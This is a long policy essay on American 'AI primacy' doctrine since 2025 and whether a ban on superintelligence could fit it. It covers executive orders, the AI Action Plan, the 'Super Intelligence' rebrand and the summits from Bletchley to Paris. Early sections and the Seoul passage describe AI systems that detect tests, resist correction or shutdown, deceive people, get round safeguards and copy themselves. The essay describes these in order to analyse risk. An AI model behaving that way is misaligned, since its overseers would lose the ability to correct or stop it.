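# American AI primacy doctrine since 2025 and the prospect of forgoing superintelligence

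## What forgoing superintelligence would require

Since January 2025 the United States government has held that the country must be first in artificial intelligence (AI) and must stay first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version of the idea, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Over the same period scientists, clergy, retired officers and tens of thousands of private citizens have asked governments to forbid superintelligence, the most powerful kind of AI that developers are trying to build. Some want the ban to be permanent. A country that accepted a ban would forgo the technology that, on some accounts, would decide who wins the race. Whether American policy could allow that depends on the kind of ban and on what "first" means.

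### Superintelligence and the problem of controlling it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, limited to economically relevant domains, and notes that researchers have not agreed on one. A ban on systems that beat all humans at "most" tasks would cover some that a ban worded with "virtually all" would allow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, which Rendall and colleagues describe as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is also distinct from "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in two words, which has been the US executive branch's official name for all artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026.

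Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend. This is hard partly because developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can then adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. The makers may reward the wrong thing, since any reward is only a proxy for what they want and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Or the reward may be fine, but the system may have learned a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training and leads to different behaviour in use. Tests do not reliably catch these problems, because frontier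 systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop it any longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes this outcome more likely but is not enough to cause it, since the system must also be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans. A system with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction even without malice towards people, because having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar thought it hard to be extremely confident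 either that the risk is large or that it does not exist.

### The case for never building it

Most people who fear loss of control want more time before superintelligence is built. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and they want a halt, possibly lasting decades, so that research can catch up. Demanding that nobody ever build superintelligence requires the stronger premise that alignment research will never catch up, in which case a temporary halt would only postpone the danger.

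The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks experts' opinions about AI risk into premises and conclusions, sets out his case in steps. On his account, advanced systems keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and control can never fail because an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Keeping such a system safe permanently would therefore mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex program. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but not reach it. A self-modifying system can also store parts of its code elsewhere, which defeats guarantees about its properties. Yampolskiy concludes that a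 lasting guarantee of safety is like a perpetual motion machine.

Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled seems strong against guarantees of safety and weaker against claims that the risk can be kept low. If control fails with a probability of 1% in any given year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A yearly risk that looks tolerable therefore becomes ruinous if it never falls. If it halves every year, the risk over all time adds up to only about 2%. The dispute is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. The comparison with perpetual motion does not help much, because physics rules out perpetual motion and nobody has shown that anything rules out a controllable mind. Yampolskiy himself quotes this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a global ban, who says that a claim of theoretical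 impossibility "dares to quantify over *every possible* mind design". *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, treats Yampolskiy's argument as having settled that no solution exists, but the argument does not settle this.

Some reasons to forgo superintelligence would remain even if alignment were completely solved. Someone would still control an aligned system, and Scher and colleagues estimate that under present conditions this would be perhaps one to ten people. Others object to building superintelligence at all. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who considers building superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

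Forgoing superintelligence would also mean giving up its potential benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how the timing of AGI would affect the length and quality of people's lives, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The best course under many of the model's settings is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

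### Four kinds of restraint

Calls to stop developing superintelligence differ most in their conditions for resuming. The best known is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement, which has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is also "strong public buy-in".

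| Restraint | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides that it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Alarm about the next systems, or a wish to buy time | A term that the parties fix at the start | Nobody has to; work resumes by default |
| Conditional prohibition (the *Statement on Superintelligence*) | A judgement that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely | A stated test; in the Statement, scientific consensus and public buy-in | Whoever judges the test; the Statement's text names no judge |
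| Rival-contingent restraint | A matching promise from a named rival, or a lead large enough to spend | The rival breaks its promise, or the lead runs out | The restrained government, from what it knows of the rival |
| Permanent ceiling | A judgement that superintelligence is never acceptable | Nothing in its own terms | Nobody; a later government would have to repeal or break it |

The Statement is a conditional prohibition, though people on both sides often argue as if it were permanent. Its two conditions describe a world in which building superintelligence would be acceptable, and some signatories hope to reach it. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, talks in Hardin's announcement of what must happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement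 of adequate safety measures. On a strict reading, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since "not lifted before" does not oblige anyone to lift the ban once they are met. But Hardin paraphrases the demand with "until", which is how most readers will take it.

The prohibition would become permanent only if one of its conditions were never met. If Yampolskiy is right, then as long as scientists judge correctly, they will never reach a well-informed consensus on safety, and the Statement will have the same effect as a permanent ceiling. The public could also refuse indefinitely, whatever the scientists concluded. People who think alignment is impossible and people who think it is twenty years away can both sign the two-line Statement, even though they disagree about how long the prohibition will last.

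The Statement does not say who would declare the conditions met. A consensus of scientists presumably includes Chinese and European ones, and "public" might mean the American electorate or everyone alive. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide before most of the world has seriously considered the matter. A government that wants to be first has reason to dislike that position, because it would give foreigners a say over when its companies may proceed.

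A pause needs no such decision, because it lapses unless someone renews it. The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, from March 2023, asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Roussel and colleagues count over 30,000 signatories. Ord prefers what he calls a moratorium because development would stay stopped until society found a compelling case for reversing the ban. His version has no end date or fixed test, and comes closest to a conditional prohibition that is lifted when the case for doing so is strong enough.

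The word "moratorium" does not settle whether a ban on superintelligence would be temporary or long-term. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* classes the Statement as a moratorium, while Bloomberg Government (2025), in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported it as a ban until the technology is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also read it as temporary, in a post headlined *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead defines a moratorium as an outright ban that states intend to keep for the long term, and distinguishes it from slowing AI down to buy time. Even a treaty that forbids superintelligence outright may be conditional. Scher and colleagues' draft would last "until the conditions surrounding AI development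 are no longer catastrophically dangerous".

A proposal can also fit more than one row. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. The deal is restraint between rivals while it lasts, but it has the purpose of a pause because its makers want superintelligence at the end.

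A permanent limit is the hardest to enforce because the technology keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit that covers large data centres today would have to cover clusters about 240 times smaller after five years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Governments would have to stop the research that drives the decline or monitor ever more machines. One commenter under the forum post thinks a permanent ban would require either a permanent stop to scientific progress in general or constant surveillance of all people and all computers, and regards both as catastrophes. He thinks a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, provided someone eventually lifts it. According to a reply in the thread, a ban would hold as long as the means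 of enforcing it improve faster than the means of evading it, and it would slow only a specific part of science. This is plausible for a few decades, but neither side offers much evidence about longer periods.

Ord does not yet know where to draw the line. He mentions a ceiling on capability, a speed limit on yearly gains, and limits on how much computation developers may devote to using AI for AI research. He also grants that a ban could leave many actors just below the threshold, ready to race when the ban ends, though a long-running ban might equally come to seem normal and become easier to maintain.

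### Three meanings of primacy

In AI policy, primacy is the position that the United States must be first in AI, stay first, and judge any limit by its effect on that lead. The term can refer to at least three aims: staying ahead of every other country by some margin, leading by as much as possible, or having no other country able to compete.

Official language moves between seeking a lead in AI and seeking dominance. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House wrote that the country should remain "the global leader in AI innovation", which requires only a lead. Its *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) referred to maintaining "global dominance" in AI "for future generations", which sounds more like having no rival and sets no end date. The White House's *President Donald J.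 Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) uses "dominance" in the heading of a passage on the AI Action Plan and other measures, then "leadership" in the passage's first sentence, so any single word is weak evidence of which goal is meant.

A government that only wants to lead in AI could accept some limits on capability without giving up that aim. Suppose American AI stands at 100 on some scale of capability and Chinese AI at 80. A pause that froze both countries at those levels would preserve the American lead. Under a permanent ceiling of 120, the United States would have to stop when it reached the limit, and its lead in capability would disappear once China reached it too. The United States could still be ahead in chips, products or how widely people use AI, so a government content with that broader kind of leadership might accept the ceiling. It would still be giving up its lead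 in capability, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

A government that wants the largest possible lead can object even to the pause, since the gap of 20 might have grown to 40. It can accept few limits except those that slow the rival more than itself. A government that wants no rival has a more basic objection to equal limits, because China remains a rival at 80 or at 120, and an agreement with China as an equal partner helps to keep it one. Such a government may also see superintelligence as the way to achieve its goal. Some writers think the first state to build it could take over the world, and Rendall and colleagues describe such a decisive advantage as a move from anarchy between states to hierarchy.

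All of this assumes that the winner controls the superintelligence it builds. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". If they are right, superintelligence serves none of the three aims. A government that wanted no rival could still refuse to build superintelligence if it thought loss of control was likely enough. Without that belief, it would need another reason to leave a rival in place and give up its best chance of removing it.

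## American primacy in AI as official documents state it

American governments already wanted to lead in AI before 2025. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to make AI systems safe and secure and to improve American innovation, competition and leadership in the technology. The summary of the order in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI law, lists both aims without ranking them (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

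In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The Commission only advises Congress and could not start such a programme itself, but its proposal treated the development of AGI as a race between countries.

Biden had pursued AI leadership and safety together, but in 2025 Trump made dominance the goal and told officials to remove any obstacles to it.

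### Dominance as policy

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and set out his own policy three days later. Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), commits the country "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Safety is not a stated purpose, and the word "safe" appears only where the order cites the title of Biden's. "Sustain" implies that the United States already dominated AI in January 2025, and "enhance" sets a goal of more dominance without specifying how much would be enough.

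The order took practical effect through a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Officials had to identify any action that was, or might be, an obstacle to dominance, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Under this test a rule is suspect if it may slow American AI, and the order does not require anyone to assess how much risk the rule removes.

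The order leaves one opening for restraint because it presents dominance as a means to flourishing, competitiveness and security. An official who expected superintelligence to escape control could argue that building it first would serve none of these goals. The administration does not make that argument in its later documents.

### The opening argument of the Action Plan

The order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Three advisers signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks, the AI and cryptocurrency adviser; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They argue that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.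 They conclude that the United States and its allies must win this race, as the United States won the space race.

The introduction argues that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will win, which presumably means the most companies, chips, data centres and users combined. Winning in this sense does not depend on being first to build a particular system, and the plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. A country could have the world's largest AI industry without building superintelligence. Taken alone, the introduction's reasoning is therefore compatible with a permanent limit on AI capabilities that applies to everyone.

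Other passages are much harder to reconcile with a permanent ceiling. In a quotation on the plan's first page, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", because rivals are racing to exploit technologies that could "reshape the global balance of power". Unchallenged dominance is the strongest of the three meanings of primacy. The chapter on innovation opens with the statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Under a permanent ceiling, America would no longer meet that requirement once China reached the limit too.

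The introduction refers to "competitors", and Trump's quotation to "global competitors", without naming China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless described the policy as being about American supremacy "in the race with China". The plan later says that China has built up its electricity grid while America's stagnated, that American officials should test Chinese AI models for censorship, and that America should counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

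### The three pillars

The plan's first pillar is innovation, and much of it removes rules. The White House asked businesses and the public which federal regulations held AI back, and told agencies to revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, had begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". In support, the plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 about regulation paralysing the technology. The same pillar promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That choice matters for any later ceiling, because nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation.

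The second pillar is infrastructure. The White House wanted faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land for new sites, and more electricity generation, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The third pillar, on diplomacy and security, has two aims. The first is to sell American AI technology, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American alliance, so that allies do not come to depend on a rival's products. The second is to deny adversaries advanced chips and the machinery for making them, an aim that is hard to reconcile with later American chip sales to China.

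The third pillar also bears on a global ban on superintelligence. The White House complained that the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies had produced too many "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, some under the influence of Chinese companies. It told diplomats to press for governance that promotes innovation and counters authoritarian influence. On export controls, it preferred agreements among willing countries to relying solely on treaty bodies with wide membership. A global ban would need China to take part, but the plan's alliances are partly meant to keep technology from China. In September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

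### Safety work in the Action Plan

The plan contains more safety work than its title suggests. It admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes it hard to predict how any specific system will behave. The White House concluded that the government should fund research so that the armed forces and other agencies could use AI where lives are at stake. A supporter of a conditional prohibition could conclude from the same admission that nobody should build a much more powerful system yet.

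| Safety measure | What the plan recommends | Stated reason | Consequence for an American developer whose system proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | A research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and priority in the national research plan | Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence | None |
| Evaluations of frontier models | Federal tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks, in partnership with developers | American systems show early what adversaries will soon have | None stated |
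| Biosecurity | Federally funded institutions must use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers | AI could help malicious actors make pathogens | None; the rule binds laboratories and their suppliers |
| Export controls | Controls on more chipmaking components, and checks on where advanced chips are | Adversaries should not have the computing power | None; the controls slow foreign developers |
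| Incident response | Standards and playbooks for failures of AI systems | Failures should do little damage to critical services | None stated; the response begins after the failure |

The rule on synthetic DNA is the strictest safety measure in the plan. The White House wanted ways to enforce it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so it did not object in principle to binding rules on catastrophic risks. It proposed no comparable rule for the companies that train the models.

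None of these measures provides for halting AI development. The closest is a suggestion that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A medical device regulator, for example, might use a bad test result to keep an AI product out of hospitals, but the developer could go on training a stronger system. The national security evaluations deal with graver dangers, but the plan does not define a level of risk that counts as failure or give any agency the power to delay a release. Federal testers might still provide the evidence a president would need to stop a dangerous project.

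### The campaign against state laws

States might try to limit AI if the federal government will not. The Action Plan was fairly moderate on this, proposing to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules but not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The administration's language hardened in the last weeks of 2025. On 24 November Trump signed the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which created a national programme for AI in science. He compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the Commission had done a year earlier. The Commission had wanted AGI itself, whereas the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

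Executive Order 14365 followed on 11 December. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and reasons that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation in order to win. Fifty different sets of state rules, on this view, are a particular burden for start-ups. The order made it American policy to sustain dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and set up several ways of putting pressure on the states:

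- The Attorney General had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal fund for broadband internet.
- Agencies had to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- Two of Trump's advisers had to draft a bill under which federal law would override conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

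The proposed bill would exempt some state laws, including those on child safety, the state's own use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state law against training superintelligence does not clearly fall under any of these exceptions, but a state limit on the size of data centres might. Because training the most powerful systems takes very large data centres, such a limit could roughly cap the power of systems trained in that state, though developers could build elsewhere.

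Trump could not cancel state laws with an executive order, so the outcome depends on courts and Congress. The question seems to have still been open by the autumn of 2026, since a legal article on Mondaq said that a future legislative package "could arguably" include preemption. States therefore kept some room to act, but they risked a federal lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, on AI and cybersecurity, that restated the doctrine but began to qualify it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes the American lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security considerations that need coordinated government action. The measures include classified benchmarks for AI models, according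 to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The policy statement in the Federal Register (2026) presents the same effort as advancing both security and "global AI dominance".

The administration's own texts give some reason to doubt that light regulation explains the American lead in AI. In January 2025, three days after Biden left office, Trump's first order on AI described the United States as having "long been at the forefront". By December he was calling Biden's policy an attempt to "paralyze" the industry, yet the United States had kept its lead under that policy. The administration could reasonably reply that Biden's order lasted only about fifteen months and that, as the Action Plan put it, the worst rules were still to come. If so, nobody has observed what heavy federal regulation would do to the lead.

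### The renaming of AI

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", and proposed calling it super intelligence. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and not to "acknowledge" the old terms where the law permits (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the official explanation that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current systems. Hindustan Times attributed the change to the technology's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community.

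"Super Intelligence" already had a meaning, as Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out at once, but Trump's order gives it a far wider one. Until Congress or a president decides otherwise, the term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes a program that recommends films, because the legal definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

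This complicates any law against superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were already proposing a ban, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), published on 23 September, described as drawing a line against "one type of AI". In the executive branch's new vocabulary, however, a ban on super intelligence would mean a ban on all AI, including film recommendations. An opponent could describe the proposal that way to voters using the government's official term.

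Careful drafting can solve the legal part of the problem. The order applies only to documents other than statutes, and its definition does not apply where the law provides another. Congress could define the forbidden systems by what they can do, and could also give them a different name. A bill that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would be more of a problem, because the agencies enforcing it would be using almost the same word every day for something much broader.

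The trouble would grow if Congress wrote the new name into law. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to send Trump legislative language defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the capabilities of current frontier systems. He also had to advise whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI, and which other statutes would need to change. A narrow definition, confined to the most powerful systems, might help supporters of a ban by giving them a legal category to use. But a broad one would make "Super Intelligence" the legal name for the whole industry, and anyone drafting a law against superintelligence would then have to distinguish what it bans from what dozens of other laws promote under the same name.

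The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and no proposed definition appears to have become public by then. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to submit the text to the President but did not require anyone to publish it.

Trump tried that day to extend the new name beyond the government. He complained on social media about a television host who kept using the word "artificial", and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make his term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* also cited an October post in which he called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge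 it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Such a rule would also make companies' statements to investors less clear, because a company trying to build superintelligence would describe its product in the same words as one selling customer service software.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the renaming order a few hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Several of the companies agreed that day to a voluntary White House Accord on AI safety. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* lists the Accord's main contents as internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference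 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

External audits could reveal that a company had lost control of a system or was about to. Press accounts of the Accord mention no audit result that would require a company to stop, and a company could break its promise by ignoring its auditor without breaking the law. Still, the administration had now accepted that outsiders should check developers' work. The Action Plan had envisaged federal testing in partnership with developers but had not asked for audits of the companies themselves.

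Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first stated purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and its second is to protect the interests of Americans, according to the announcement quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government.

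According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing media reports, the Force's charter requires a report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. Such a duty would be a change of direction because it would make a voluntary practice mandatory, but it would only require developers to report, not to stop work.

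At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted the charter and asked the President's council of science advisers to study risks in three areas. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area could cover loss of control, the main reason people give for forgoing superintelligence. The Action Plan never discussed loss of control directly, and if the advisers take it seriously, the Force's report may be the first document from this administration to examine it. The report is due in the first half of February 2027, and the exact date depends on whether the 120 days began with the announcement or the first meeting.

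Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Both supervise activities that the government wants to continue, though they can act against individual firms. A system built on that model might one day restrain a reckless developer, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing a ban on superintelligence, which every leading developer is trying to build. Some Democrats doubt that the Force will produce even modest protections. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

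### The case for being first

The administration's best argument starts from the benefits. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio expect AI to bring new materials, medicines, energy sources and forms of education, as well as advances in science and mathematics, which they call "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". If they are even half right, every year of delay means lost lives and income. They also expect countries that cannot buy American AI to turn to America's rivals and become dependent on them. If the American government held back, it would then lose influence over how the rest of the world used the technology, and might not slow the technology down at all.

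Clayton has also claimed that being first makes the risks of AI easier to address. The Action Plan gives a reason for this. Because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If federal testers find that a new American model can hack into power stations, the operators have some months to prepare before a hostile government has a similar model.

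This argument seems right about misuse, where the danger comes from someone else's later copy of a capability. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the first system is itself dangerous. The country that builds superintelligence first would have no one else's mistakes to learn from, and advance knowledge is of little use if nobody can correct the system. A leader does have more time to slow down and be careful before the next step, but nothing in the orders or the Action Plan calls for using the lead that way.

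Taken together, the documents and their authors' statements rest on seven premises:

1. AI will bring economic and military benefits large enough to change the balance of power between states.
2. The United States is in a race for those benefits, chiefly with China, and its rivals will keep going whatever it does.
3. The leading country will gain something that the others cannot have, which ranges from setting global standards to unchallenged dominance.
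4. Regulation slows American companies, and the lack of it helps to explain why they lead.
5. Government and industry can manage the dangers of AI while development continues, so safety is no reason to limit it.
6. Being first makes those dangers easier to manage.
7. The country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it.

Officials assert most of the first six premises in some form, though they tend to imply the second half of premise 2. They leave the seventh unstated, although the argument depends on it more than on any other.

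None of these documents names a point at which the race is won and the country may stop, so an official who wanted to propose a ceiling once America had won could not tell from them when that would be. The Action Plan compares AI with the space race, which had a recognisable finish in the promised Moon landing, but the plan sets no equivalent for AI. Trump's instructions are to "sustain and enhance" dominance, to "achieve and maintain" it, and to make sure that America "continues to lead".

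## The Paris summit and the rejection of safety as a reason for limits

The premise that safety is no reason to limit AI was new to American policy in 2025. Under Biden, American officials had agreed with other governments that the dangers of advanced AI called for action, at summits in Britain and then South Korea. Vance broke with that position in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office.

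### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They listed misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for something close to loss of control. They said both dangers arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

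The commitments that followed were mild. Governments would share evidence about risks, develop their own policies in response and act "as appropriate". They would also keep regulation proportionate and favourable to innovation. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading developers and recognised the importance of working together on testing, according to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023).

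At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and a representative of the EU agreed on a statement about AI safety, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called this the first agreement to develop shared thresholds.

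Several developers went further than the ministers. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised to publish their own risk thresholds and to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise was voluntary, and critics thought it too weak, but it works like a small conditional ban because a developer that finds too much risk has to stop until it can reduce it. None of these agreements prohibited superintelligence, but the American government had accepted the reasoning that would support a ban.

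### Vance's case against safety rules

Vance opened his speech by telling delegates he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had given an earlier summit its name (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said people at such conferences were usually too averse to risk, and that AI called for "precisely the opposite". The opportunities he described were new jobs, better health care, stronger national security and freer expression. He compared AI to the steam engine and predicted that it would make workers more productive but "never replace human beings".

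Vance's argument depends on his prediction that AI will only ever assist workers, so it does not extend to superintelligence. An employer with access to superintelligence would have little reason to hire a person for most office work. A ban would forgo nothing if Vance is right, because nobody will build superintelligence, and if he is wrong, the benefits he described are those of a different and much weaker technology.

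Vance then said that the people demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a dominant company requested safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He also said that the EU's data protection law had burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had simply blocked European users.

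This is a reasonable worry about many rules. A licence that costs every developer $10 million a year would be a minor expense for a large company but could put a start-up out of business. But a cap on capability would restrict the dominant companies first, because they are the nearest to superintelligence, while a start-up well below the cap could keep improving and catch up. A pause might protect the dominant companies if it froze the present ranking. Either way, a company's motive for requesting a safety rule does not show whether the danger is real.

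Vance next argued against cooperating with authoritarian states, some of which, he said, had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He warned that partnering with such a regime "never pays off in the long-term" and meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples were subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, which are well-known Chinese exports. His warning was about buying technology, whereas a treaty to forbid superintelligence would require either some trust in China or inspections good enough to do without it. Vance's argument makes trusting China hard to defend, but he did not address inspections.

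He also promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", so he did accept danger as a reason to limit adversaries' AI.

The most quoted line in Vance's speech is that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". It comes from a passage about energy, in which he complained that some of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He said the future would belong to those who built power plants and chip factories. Vance was partly criticizing European energy policy, but he also treated worry about safety as a distraction from winning.

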